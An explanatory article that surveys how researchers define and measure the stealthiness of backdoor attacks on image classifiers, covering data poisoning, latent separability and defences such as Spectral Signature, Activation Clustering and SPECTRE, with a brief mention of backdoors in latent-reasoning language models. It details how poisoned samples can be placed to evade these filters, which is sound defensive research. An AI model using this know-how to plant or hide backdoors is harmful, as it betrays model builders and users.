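# What "stealthiness" means for backdoor attacks: separability in representation space and survival under defences

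## How a backdoor is planted and who might notice it

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it gives ordinary answers to ordinary inputs, but gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering some of the examples from which the model learns, which is known as data poisoning, or by interfering with the training itself. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, mostly on networks that sort images into classes. They regularly describe new attacks as "stealthy", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, call the property "inconsistently defined and measured". An attack that is stealthy in one sense can be far from stealthy in another.

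### A hundred images out of fifty thousand

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker wants any network trained on it to classify a picture as "frog" whenever the picture has a small bright patch in one corner. The patch is the trigger and "frog" is the target class. The attacker picks 100 training images from other classes, such as trucks and dogs, pastes the patch onto each and changes their labels to "frog". These images are the poisoned samples, and their share of the training set, here 0.2%, is the poisoning rate. Someone else then downloads the altered collection and trains a network on it in the usual way.

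The network still learns about frogs from the 5,000 real frogs. But it also has to fit a hundred patched trucks and dogs labelled "frog", and the easiest way is to learn that the patch means "frog". The attacker can then paste the patch onto a new picture of a truck to make the network label it a frog. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) ran essentially this experiment on ResNet18, a common network, choosing the hundred images at random. On average over five runs, the network classified 99.9% of the patched test images as the target class.

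That 99.9% is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. If F(x) is the network's answer for an image x, T(x) is the same image with the patch on it and t is the target class, then ASR is the probability that F(T(x)) = t. Clean accuracy is the probability that F(x) equals the true label when there is no patch. The exact definition of ASR varies between papers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an average over the whole test set, which in this example includes a thousand real frogs. A network without a backdoor would also classify those images as frogs, so its ASR would be about 10%. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) counts only triggered images that the network gets wrong, so a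 network without a backdoor scores close to zero.

Attackers often change the labels, but they don't have to. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures of frogs and keeps their correct labels, so anyone who compares the pictures with the labels will find no mismatch.

Qi and colleagues write a classifier as two steps, F(x) = l(f(x)). The first step, f, is the feature extractor. It contains nearly all of the network and turns an image into a list of numbers (512 of them in ResNet18). The second step, l, is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. The list of numbers is the image's representation, and the space of all such lists is the representation space, or latent space. For the backdoor to work, a patched truck's representation has to fall in the region that the last layer classifies as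 "frog". That region is large, and nothing in ordinary training forces the patched trucks to be close to the real frogs in it. A representation depends on the network as well as the image, so the same patched truck will have quite different representations in a backdoored network and in one that was never trained on the poison.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker in the frog example never touches the network. In *SCR* (2026), a paper on finding poisoned images, the attacker also contributes only data, and can alter some images and, if necessary, their labels, but has no control over the model or its training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to show that this little control is enough. It attacked face recognition, where the trigger could be a pair of reading glasses, and reached an ASR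 above 90% by adding only about 50 poisoned samples to some 600,000 clean ones. The attacker in that paper had not seen the clean samples, whereas the one in He and colleagues' work can see the whole training set.

A stronger attacker runs the training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who lacks the computers to train a network and sends a description of it to a contractor. The contractor returns the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what the network does. Before returning them, a dishonest contractor may poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes one victim who downloads a poisoned dataset from a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and another who has clean data but hands the training to the attacker.

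*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, labels the two threat models "data poisoning" and "training controllable". It classifies the patch attack named after *BadNets* as data poisoning. The attack requires only pasting a patch onto some images and changing their labels, although Gu and colleagues allowed their contractor to do more.

An attacker's options for hiding a backdoor depend on whether they control only the data or the whole training process. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker who controls only data has to keep the poisoning rate low, usually at 5% or less, to avoid alerting whoever builds the model. A malicious builder doesn't have this constraint and can poison the entire training set. The builder can also make concealment part of the training goal by rewarding the network for representing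 triggered images much like clean ones. Qi and colleagues list half a dozen attacks that do this. A data contributor can influence those representations only by choosing and altering images. An attack called DFBA edits the weights directly and poisons no training images, so it has no poisoned samples to blend in with clean ones. For this sort of reason, Tajalli and colleagues, who tested DFBA alongside nine other attacks, warn against treating their results as a ranking.

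### What the defender can look at

A defender might examine the training images, the pictures that arrive once the network is in use, or the finished network itself. Few defenders can examine all three. The defender in *SCR* holds the complete training set, controls the training and has a small set of trusted clean images, but does not know whether any of the training data is poisoned, how much of it is, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. The customer in *BadNets* has a finished network and some test images. That customer never sees the hundred patched pictures, so it doesn't matter to them how well the pictures blend in with the real frogs. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it. Defences that only clean the data beforehand are rare.

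Defenders also differ in what they do. Detection only determines whether an image contains a trigger or a network has a backdoor. In filtering, the defender acts on such judgements about single images, by removing suspicious ones from the training set and retraining or, once the network is in use, by refusing to answer suspicious queries. In the frog example, the defender has to find 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and a filter that wrongly flags just 1% of the clean images will remove 499 of them.

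Repair changes the network itself, for instance by removing neurons that seem to serve the backdoor or by training a little further on clean images. An owner can retrain a network as a precaution without ever learning whether it had a backdoor. Someone who does detect a backdoor may discard the network instead of repairing it.

A defence can detect most of the poisoned samples and still fail to disarm the attack, as an experiment by Qi and colleagues shows. They tested Spectral Signature, a filter that discards training images with outlying representations, against two attacks called ISSBA and TaCT. It caught 63.5% of the poisoned samples for ISSBA and 62.9% for TaCT, and discarded about 4% of the clean images each time. When they retrained the network on the remaining images, the attack success rate fell to 1.1% for ISSBA but was still 96.4% for TaCT. Presumably the result depends on whether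 the remaining poisoned images are enough to teach the network the rule, which can't be determined from the share caught.

### Normal behaviour on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues already called their backdoors stealthy, meaning that they could pass a customer's validation test. The customer keeps back some images, none of which has a trigger, and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed figure. Validation alone could not expose the attack, because in a test on handwritten digits the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and in some cases slightly below it.

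In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for networks with three different stickers as triggers. They consider these results comparable. But when the sticker was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked accuracy for each class might have noticed the drop.

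This oldest sense of "stealthy", unchanged clean accuracy, is still used. Later in 2017, Chen and colleagues also reasoned that a backdoor is hard to detect because performance on normal inputs stays high. Eight years later, Abbasi and colleagues still equate a smaller change in clean accuracy with "higher stealth". He and colleagues focus on other kinds of stealth, but they too say, in an appendix, that better clean accuracy makes their attack more stealthy.

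Attackers have good reason to preserve a model's accuracy on clean inputs, but almost all attacks do this, so clean accuracy is nearly useless for comparing them. Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different attacks, most of them at two poisoning rates. The network without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 94.7%, and the backdoored ones fell between 93.4% and 95.0%. With 10,000 test images, chance alone gives each figure a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points, and variation between training runs adds to that. Most of the gaps in the comparison are a few tenths of a point, which is too small to support a ranking.

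One exception is WaNet, an attack that warps the image very slightly instead of pasting something onto it. It lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, and by 8.6 points on Imagenette at the lower of two poisoning rates. Measuring clean accuracy can therefore occasionally expose a clumsy attack. Yet many papers cite WaNet as a model of stealth because people can hardly see its trigger.

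It is not surprising that nearly every attack preserves clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues made this one of the attacker's goals, as a threshold to clear, and later definitions of a backdoor kept it, so an attack that wrecked clean accuracy would hardly count as a backdoor. When 49,900 of 50,000 training images are unchanged, there is also little reason to expect accuracy to change. The customer would have trouble noticing a small drop anyway, because they would need a cleanly trained copy of the same network for comparison, and a customer who had one would not need the contractor's.

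In Qi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy could not have predicted which of two attacks would survive a defence. One was the plain patch attack. The other was their own Adap-Patch, which also uses patches but aims to keep the poisoned samples from standing out in representation space. Both left the network with a clean accuracy of 91.5%, against 92.0% without poison, and their ASRs were 99.9% and 97.5%. The researchers then applied SPECTRE, a stronger filter of the same general kind as Spectral Signature, and retrained the network. The patch attack's ASR fell to 0.8%, while Adap-Patch's was still 94.8%.

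Abad and colleagues give two other main meanings that "hidden" could have when researchers say that one attack is better hidden than another. The first is that the poisoned samples lie close, in representation space, to the clean samples of the target class. The second is that the attack still works after a defender has tried to stop it. Papers on defences seldom help clarify the term, since only 9 of the 183 that Abad and colleagues surveyed report any results on the stealthiness of the attacks they test.

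## Distance from the centre of the target class

A truck image with a trigger patch and the label "frog" should be easy to pick out if its representation lies far from those of real frogs. Using this idea, He and colleagues defined an attack as stealthier the closer its poisoned samples lie to the centre of the target class's clean samples in representation space. They added the formal definition while revising the paper, at a reviewer's request, and published it in November 2024.

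### Two distances in two networks

The centre of a class is the average of its clean training images' representations. For the frogs in CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 network, that means averaging 5,000 lists of 512 numbers, position by position. An image's distance from the centre is the Euclidean distance between its representation and that average, which is the square root of the sum of the 512 squared differences.

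He and colleagues measure two such distances for each image that the attacker selects. The first, d_o, describes the image before the attack. Train a network on clean data, show it the truck without the patch, and measure how far the truck lies from the centre of the trucks. The second, d_t, describes the same image after the attack. Train a network on the poisoned data, show it the truck with the patch, and measure how far it lies from the centre of the frogs. Write f for the clean network's feature extractor, f̃ for the backdoored network's, and T(x) for the image x with the trigger. Then

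d_o(x) = ‖f(x) − m_y‖ and d_t(x) = ‖f̃(T(x)) − m̃_t‖,

where m_y is the centre of the original class y in the clean network and m̃_t is the centre of the target class t in the backdoored one. The centre distance in the definition is d_t.

The definition in the paper's appendix contains a misprint. The text refers to the centre of the target class, but the last formula has the subscript of the original class. Taken literally, that formula would score a patched truck best if it stayed among the trucks, where its label "frog" would make it conspicuous. The formula for d_t in the same appendix has the correct subscript.

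He and colleagues plotted the two distances against each other for the patch attack and for Blend, an attack that mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, and found a negative correlation. Trucks close to the centre of their own class in the clean network tended to end up far from the frogs in the backdoored one. The paper gives scatter plots but no coefficient, so it is hard to say how strong the relationship is. It may arise because a typical truck still looks very much like a truck with a patch on it, and the network still detects its truck features. An attacker who picks images at random will mostly get typical ones, which is why He and colleagues think random selection makes attacks easy to detect.

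Their alternative is to poison images to which a clean network gives about equal probability of belonging to the true class and the target class. A large d_o would not be enough, because a truck that looks like a car can lie far from the other trucks without being any closer to the frogs.

The distance also has to be measured in representation space. He and colleagues found no obvious relationship between an image's distance from its class average in raw pixels and its distance in representation space. They then removed the images far from their class average in pixels, about 12% of the training set, and retrained the network. The patch attack, with images chosen by their method, still had an ASR of 90.7%, down from 93.6%.

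### A model with two discs

He and colleagues use a simplified model to show why distance should matter to a defender. Two classes, say frogs and trucks, lie in a plane, each spread evenly over a disc of radius r, with the frogs' disc centred at zero. The attacker adds a trigger that shifts a single truck by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, and labels that truck "frog". A support vector machine (SVM) then learns to separate the classes with the straight line that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. The plane stands for the representation space, and the SVM for the last layer of a network, which is also linear.

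The defender in this model looks for outliers using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a class is spread. In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In more dimensions, its square is (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ), where z is the point, μ is the class mean, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Moving away from the mean in a direction where frogs vary little increases the distance more than moving equally far in a direction where they vary a lot.

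Theorem 4.2 in the paper shows that, as the number of clean samples grows, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a poisoned point at position z tends to 4‖z‖²/r², and the probability that it differs from this limit by more than any fixed margin shrinks exponentially.

The factor of 4 comes from the shape of the disc. A thin ring at distance ρ from the centre contains a share (2ρ/r²)dρ of the disc's area, so the average squared distance from the centre is the integral of ρ² · 2ρ/r² from 0 to r, which is r²/2. Because the disc is symmetric, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance r²/4, half of that average. Multiplying by S⁻¹ therefore means multiplying by 4/r².

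Set r = 1. A clean frog never scores more than 4, even at the very edge of the disc, and the average frog scores 2. A poisoned point at a distance of 1.5 from the centre scores 9, and one at a distance of 3 scores 36. (The 4 is specific to the plane. For an evenly filled ball in d dimensions the factor is d + 2, so with 512 dimensions a clean point could score up to 514. The point at 1.5 would still score 2.25 times the clean maximum.)

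A defender who knew the disc's boundary would catch both poisoned points, since any point that scores above 4 lies outside it. But real classes don't have sharp edges, so the defender has to choose a cut-off that keeps most of the clean images. A cut-off of 10 would catch the point that scores 36 and miss the one that scores 9.

### Why hiding costs effectiveness

In the same model, moving the poisoned point closer to the frogs lowers its score and makes it harder to detect, but also makes the attack less effective when there is no defence. The SVM separates the trucks from the frogs and the poisoned point with a line halfway between the edge of the truck disc and the poisoned point. A poisoned point close to the trucks therefore pushes the line towards them, and more of the trucks end up on the frog side once they have the trigger. He et al. call this the trade-off between effectiveness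 and stealthiness (Remark 4.8).

This example uses invented numbers that fit the paper's geometry to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose both discs have radius 1, the centre of the trucks is 4.5 from the centre of the frogs, and the trigger moves every truck 2 straight towards the frogs. The triggered trucks then fill a disc that extends from 1.5 to 3.5 from the frogs' centre.

| Distance of the poisoned point from the frogs' centre | Its outlier score | Distance of the boundary from the frogs' centre | Triggered trucks classified as frogs |
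|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned point | – | 2.25 | 34% |
| 1.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 36 | 3.25 | 93% |

The trigger alone makes the classifier label trucks as frogs about a third of the time, because in this model it moves trucks towards the frogs even without poisoning. The better-hidden poisoned point adds 16 percentage points to that rate, and the conspicuous one adds 59. In this model, a poisoned point inside the frogs' disc would be perfectly hidden, with a score of no more than 4, but it would add nothing because it would already be on the correct side of the line.

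Moving the poisoned point closer to the trucks helps the attacker only up to a limit. If the patched truck stays among the other trucks, no straight line can separate the classes any more. An SVM that tolerates a few errors will then misclassify the point and leave the boundary where it was. He and colleagues point out in Remark 4.9 that the attacker would have to poison more samples for the attack to work, which also makes it less stealthy. In that situation, a sample nearer the boundary can be both more effective and stealthier.

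Real networks show a milder version of the trade-off. When He and colleagues replaced the hundred randomly chosen images with images near the boundary, the ASR without a defence fell from 99.9% to 93.6% for the patch attack and from 89.7% to 86.5% for Blend. But the boundary images did better in most of the tests with defences. Mixing some random images back in raised the patch attack's ASR to 98.5% and slightly reduced its resistance to defences. Using only images very close to the boundary lowered the ASR both with and without defences, so beyond some point the attacker loses effectiveness without gaining stealth.

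### A hundred poisoned samples instead of one

In the model, a single poisoned point can move the decision boundary, because a hard-margin SVM must classify every training point correctly, however many clean ones there are. Attackers of real networks use dozens or hundreds of poisoned samples, which change the mean and covariance that the defender uses to judge those samples.

An extension of the disc model shows this. Suppose that a fraction p of the samples labelled "frog" is poisoned, and that these all lie at one point, at distance D from the true centre of the frogs. The mean moves towards them, the variance in their direction grows, and each one's score falls from 4D²/r² to (1 − p)D²/(r²/4 + pD²). If D = 3 and r = 1, a lone point scores 36. With 100 poisoned samples among 5,000 real frogs, each scores about 21. With 2,500 (a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10), each scores 1.8, slightly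 less than the average real frog.

Statisticians call this effect masking. An outlier test that gives a single poisoned sample a score of 36 no longer flags the poisoned samples when there are 2,500 of them, even though they are just as far from the frogs. SPECTRE, the stronger of the two filters that Qi and colleagues tested, uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which a minority of unusual points can't distort very much. The poisoned samples would also be conspicuous as a tight group, but each sample's distance from the centre doesn't capture that.

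The model also leaves out learning. It shifts every truck in the plane by the same amount, fixed in advance, whereas in a network, training on the poisoned data determines where the patched trucks go. The theorem can help explain why images near the boundary end up closer to the target class, but it can't predict d_t for a given attack and network.

### Rescaling the representation

A more basic problem is that d_t has no natural unit. Suppose we multiply all 512 numbers in a backdoored network's representation by ten and divide the weights of the last layer by ten. The last layer computes the same sums as before, so the network gives the same answer for every image, but d_t is ten times as large. A d_t of 5 in one network and 50 in another might therefore describe the same classifier, and an attacker who controls the training could make d_t as small as they like without making the backdoor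 any harder to detect.

Dividing d_t by the typical distance of a clean frog from the centre solves this if all coordinates are scaled by the same factor, but not if only some are. For example, one poisoned sample might differ from the centre only by 3 in the first coordinate, and another only by 2 in the second, so the second sample is closer. If we double the second coordinate and halve the matching weights, the classifier is unchanged, but the second sample is now farther away, at a distance of 4. So even the ranking of samples by distance from the centre depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

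Neither change affects the Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix stretches with the data. In the disc model, the Mahalanobis distance gives the same ranking as the Euclidean distance because a disc is equally wide in every direction, but real classes may not be. It is also much harder to estimate than the Euclidean distance. For a representation of 512 numbers, the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, fewer than the number of dimensions, so the matrix computed from one class has no inverse and the formula can't be used without modification.

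Another option is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers, so uniform rescaling doesn't affect it, but stretching a single coordinate can. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) uses it to compare images with the centre of the target class at every layer of a network. Across six attacks, the gap between clean and poisoned images was widest in the second half of the network, but not always in the layer just before the final classification, where He and colleagues measure it. For a patch attack on traffic signs, clean and poisoned images were hard to tell apart in that layer. Jebreel and colleagues explain that the trigger takes effect in the later layers and pulls the poisoned images towards the target class. An attack can therefore have a small centre distance in the usual layer and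 a much larger one a few layers earlier.

### A centre with no samples near it

A class can form more than one cluster. For example, half of the frog pictures might show green frogs on leaves and the other half brown frogs in mud, and the network might represent them as two discs of radius 1, one centred 4 units to the left of the overall mean and the other 4 units to the right. A poisoned sample exactly at that mean would have a centre distance of zero, the best possible result, even though every real frog picture would be at a distance of 3 to 5 units.

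The Mahalanobis distance also fails here because it is always zero at the mean. A defender who measured the distance to the nearest clean sample would get 3 for the poisoned sample, whereas real frogs have others right next to them.

The poisoned samples can also split into groups. Tajalli and colleagues found that poisoned samples from WaNet, the warping attack, formed subgroups according to their original class. If patched trucks were close to the frogs and patched ships were far away, the average centre distance would not describe either group.

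### Backdoors that do not work

If the network never learns to associate the patch with frogs, it will represent a patched truck much like any other truck, far from the frogs. In the disc model with the trucks 4.5 away, a truck at the centre of its class scores 81 if the trigger doesn't move it, compared with 36 for the conspicuous poisoned point. Judged by centre distance, this would be a very poorly hidden backdoor, although there is no working backdoor.

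He and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the network assigns the triggered image to the target class, so their definition covers only cases in which the backdoor works. If an attack succeeds on 30% of images, d_t describes only those 30%. The distance also depends on which images the evaluator uses. If a network memorises the hundred patched trucks in its training set without applying the rule to new ones, d_t could be small for the training images and large for new ones. In a clean-label attack, the altered training images are real frogs, so they probably lie near the frogs' centre already. The distance of the patched trucks that the attacker later shows to the network is more informative.

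Other measures can instead make a failed backdoor look well hidden. DSWD, which Tajalli and colleagues use, compares the representations of triggered test images as a whole with those of clean ones. If the trigger has no effect, there is little difference between them. They tested BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours of an image, on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR was 98.4% and the DSWD was 1.36. At 0.3%, the DSWD fell to 0.049, but the ASR also fell to 4.7%, so the low DSWD is not evidence of good concealment.

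Tajalli and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting any measure of this kind together with the ASR. A single training run may not be enough for that. When they trained WaNet on CIFAR-10 five times with different random seeds, the ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the attack left smaller traces in the two runs with the weaker backdoors.

### What a defender can calculate

To calculate d_t, a defender would need to know the trigger, the target class and which training samples are clean, and usually doesn't. Tajalli and colleagues describe a similar limitation in their own measures, which they intend for benchmarks and audits. Only one of these measures can be calculated from a network's weights alone, while the others need clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned samples.

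A defender with 5,100 images labelled "frog", 100 of them poisoned, can only calculate the centre of the mixture. This is close to the real frogs' mean, since the poisoned samples shift it just 2% of the way towards their own mean. With 2,500 poisoned samples and the same 5,000 clean ones, they shift it a third of the way, and every distance the defender measures from it will be misleading.

A defender with a small set of trusted images avoids much of this. Jebreel and colleagues gave their defender 10% of the test images (1,000 for CIFAR-10), all known to be clean. The defender uses them to calculate a centre for each class, then compares every new image with the centre of the class the network assigns it. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class. It adds up the cosine similarities in three neighbouring layers and flags the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard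 deviations below the average for clean images.

On CIFAR-10, this method flagged an average of 98.1% of the triggered images across six attacks, and 1.3% of the clean ones. On the traffic signs, it flagged all of the triggered images and 5.9% of the clean ones. A defender can evidently use distance from a class centre effectively without being able to calculate d_t. However, the six attacks hide their triggers in various ways, and unlike the attack by He and colleagues, none selects images to lie close to the target class.

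## Whether poisoned and clean samples form separate groups

Centre distance measures each poisoned sample separately. A defender who has the whole training set can also check whether the samples labelled "frog" fall into two groups. Poisoned samples can form a separate group even when none of them stands out on its own, and they can each look slightly odd without forming a group.

### A knot and a ring

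In the disc model, 5,000 frogs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and there are 100 poisoned samples. In one case, the poisoned samples form a cluster of radius 0.02, centred 0.1 from the frogs' centre. In another, they are scattered around the rim, between 0.9 and 1 from the centre.

The knot is far better hidden than the scattered samples when measured by distance from the centre. Its samples are about 0.1 away, compared with 0.67 for the average frog and about 0.95 for the scattered samples. But the knot covers only 0.04% of the disc, an area that would normally contain two frogs, so anyone who plotted the data would notice a hundred extra points there. The scattered samples share the rim with about 950 real frogs, and a defender who deleted everything in it would lose more than nine frogs for every poisoned sample removed.

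So two attacks can rank in opposite orders on the two properties. Latent separability also depends on how the defender looks for groups, because each of the usual tests detects only groups of a certain shape.

### The widest direction

The filter called Spectral Signature comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, who also gave a formal definition of separability. They treat the samples with one label as a mixture of a clean population D and a poisoned population W, with a share ε of poisoned samples. This is the share within the class, so 100 poisoned samples among 5,000 frogs give ε = 1/51, or about 2%. Let μ be the mean of the mixture and v the direction in which the mixture varies most (the top eigenvector of its covariance matrix). D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t satisfies

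Pr[|⟨X − μ, v⟩| > t] < ε for X from D, and Pr[|⟨X − μ, v⟩| < t] < ε for X from W.

The quantity |⟨X − μ, v⟩| is a sample's distance from the mean along v. Very few clean samples lie beyond the threshold and very few poisoned ones lie below it, so the defender can rank the samples by this distance and discard those with the largest distances. Tran and colleagues discard 1.5n samples, where n is the largest number of poisoned samples they expect.

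They also prove a sufficient condition. If neither population has a variance above σ² in any direction, the two are separable whenever

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Mixing two populations adds variance along the line joining their means, equal to ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between the means. If the means are far enough apart, this extra variance makes v point roughly along that line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the fraction of a population that can lie far from its mean, then gives the threshold.

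For ε = 1/51, the squared gap must be at least 306σ², which puts the means 17.5σ apart. With 500 poisoned samples (ε = 1/11), 8.1σ is enough. These gaps are large because the condition has to work for populations of any shape. An attack that doesn't meet it may still be easy to detect. In the disc model σ is 0.5, so a knot of 100 samples at a distance of 3 is only 6σ away, but v points straight at it and every poisoned sample scores higher than every frog. The knot near the centre is not detected by this test, because its samples score lower than most frogs in every direction.

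Tran and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 show how a small group can affect the widest direction. They altered one pixel in some pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". This moved the class mean by 6.2, less than a tenth of its length, but raised the largest singular value, which reflects the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613. In tests with 500 poisoned samples and a ResNet, the filter left at most seven of them. With 250, it left 57 in the worst case, but after retraining the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a cleanly trained network. The filter also removed every poisoned sample from a target class with two natural groups, "pets", which Tran and colleagues made by merging cats and dogs.

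A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described an attack whose poisoned training images have correct labels and no visible trigger. The target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of those were poisoned.

### Splitting a class in two

Activation Clustering looks for two clusters rather than one extreme direction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the untrusted data, collect the representations of all samples with a given label and compress each one to ten numbers. They then divide these compressed representations into two clusters using 2-means, which minimises the total squared distance from each point to the mean of its cluster.

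The algorithm returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender needs a further test. The defender can compare the clusters' sizes, since clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30 in these experiments, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. The defender can also retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed samples. If most of them get a label that differs from their label in the training set, they are probably poisoned. This retraining test was the most reliable but required the most computation.

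The defender can also use the silhouette score. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the silhouette score is the average over all samples. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means the two clusters are compact and far apart. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, although one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

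Researchers who know which samples are poisoned also use the silhouette score to measure how separate the two populations are. With the true groups, the score is about −0.26 for the knot and 0.17 for the ring, so the knot appears less separate than the scattered samples, even though a plot would show the opposite. This happens because the 5,000 frogs dominate the average, and most of them are closer to the knot in the middle than to a typical other frog. When only the poisoned samples are averaged, the score is about 0.97 for the knot and −0.10 for the ring.

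The 2-means step also has trouble with small groups. If the knot is back at a distance of 3, well outside the disc, isolating its 100 samples reduces the total squared distance by about 880, but splitting the frogs in half reduces it by about 1,150, so the algorithm splits the frogs. With 500 samples in the knot, isolating them reduces the total by about 4,100 and splitting the frogs reduces it by about 2,200, so the algorithm finds the poison. Most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues had 10% to 33% poison in the target class, so they hardly tested this weakness.

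### Poison in a narrow direction

Real classes vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the frogs have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction, perhaps because their backgrounds differ a lot, and 0.5 in another. If 100 poisoned samples lie 3 from the centre in the narrow direction, they are six standard deviations out. But Spectral Signature scores samples along the widest direction, where the poisoned ones score close to zero, so it would discard 150 clean frogs and keep the poisoned samples.

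In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that this happens often in real networks. With 125 poisoned samples and a one-pixel trigger, the attack success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after Spectral Signature filtering and retraining, because the filter had removed clean images and so increased the poisoned share.

Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, this means dividing by 5 in the wide direction and by 0.5 in the narrow one. The poisoned samples are now at 6, and they raise the total variance in their direction to 1.67, compared with 0.98 in the other, so the data now varies most in the direction in which the poisoned samples lie.

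But the defender doesn't know the covariance of the clean samples. If they whiten with the covariance of all samples, including the poisoned ones, the variance becomes exactly 1 in every direction, so no direction is widest. This is masking again, and it removes the signal completely. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical example in which a filter based on ordinary whitening picks a random direction and does not reduce the share of poisoned samples.

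SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator of the mean and covariance. If the clean samples follow a Gaussian distribution and there are enough of them, the estimator's error depends on the share of poisoned samples and not on where the attacker puts them. The number of samples required grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 images per class, too few for 4,096 dimensions. So they first reduced the data to a few dozen directions, choosing the number automatically because no fixed number worked for every attack.

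The last step gives each whitened sample h an outlier score,

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)),

where S is the covariance of the whitened data, including any poison, and I is the identity matrix. With α = 0, the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, it approaches the squared distance along the widest direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, a compromise that allows for poison spread over several directions. For one attack with 500 poisoned samples, the widest direction alone missed 118 of them and the compromise missed none.

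They then repeated their experiments, leaving out parts of the method. Of 125 poisoned samples with the one-pixel trigger, the filter removed none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. For an attack that used two wave patterns as triggers, the counts were 0, 0 and 124.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a paper on language models that reason in vectors instead of words, reports the same weakness of the widest direction. When the model had only partly learned the backdoor, a spectral test distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.992 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Once the model had fully learned it, the AUC fell to 0.587, because the widest direction then reflected the difference between the clean classes.

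### The latent separability assumption

According to Qi and colleagues, these defences share the latent separability assumption. Suppose a network is trained in the usual way on the poisoned data, and let H_c be the set of its representations of all training samples labelled c. The assumption is that the poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in H_t, where t is the target class, while H_c is a single homogeneous cluster for every other class. Such a defence needs a criterion for identifying the heterogeneous class and a way of dividing it in two.

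A clean class with two natural clusters can cause a false alarm. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on networks nobody has poisoned, and found that many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included triggered ones. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, note a similar problem for detectors that look for a class with extreme statistics, since a clean class that is easy to distinguish from all the others can look like a target class.

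SCAn, a defence from *Demon in the Variant* (2019), estimates the natural variation within a class from the other classes. It models each representation as r = μ + e, where μ is the identity of the class and e is variation such as lighting or pose, and assumes that e has the same distribution in every class. It then tests whether one identity or two better explain the samples with a given label. SCAn was designed to counter TaCT, the same paper's attack, in which the trigger works only on images from a chosen class. Under TaCT, poisoned and clean samples overlap so much along the two directions of greatest variance that Activation Clustering could not identify the target class.

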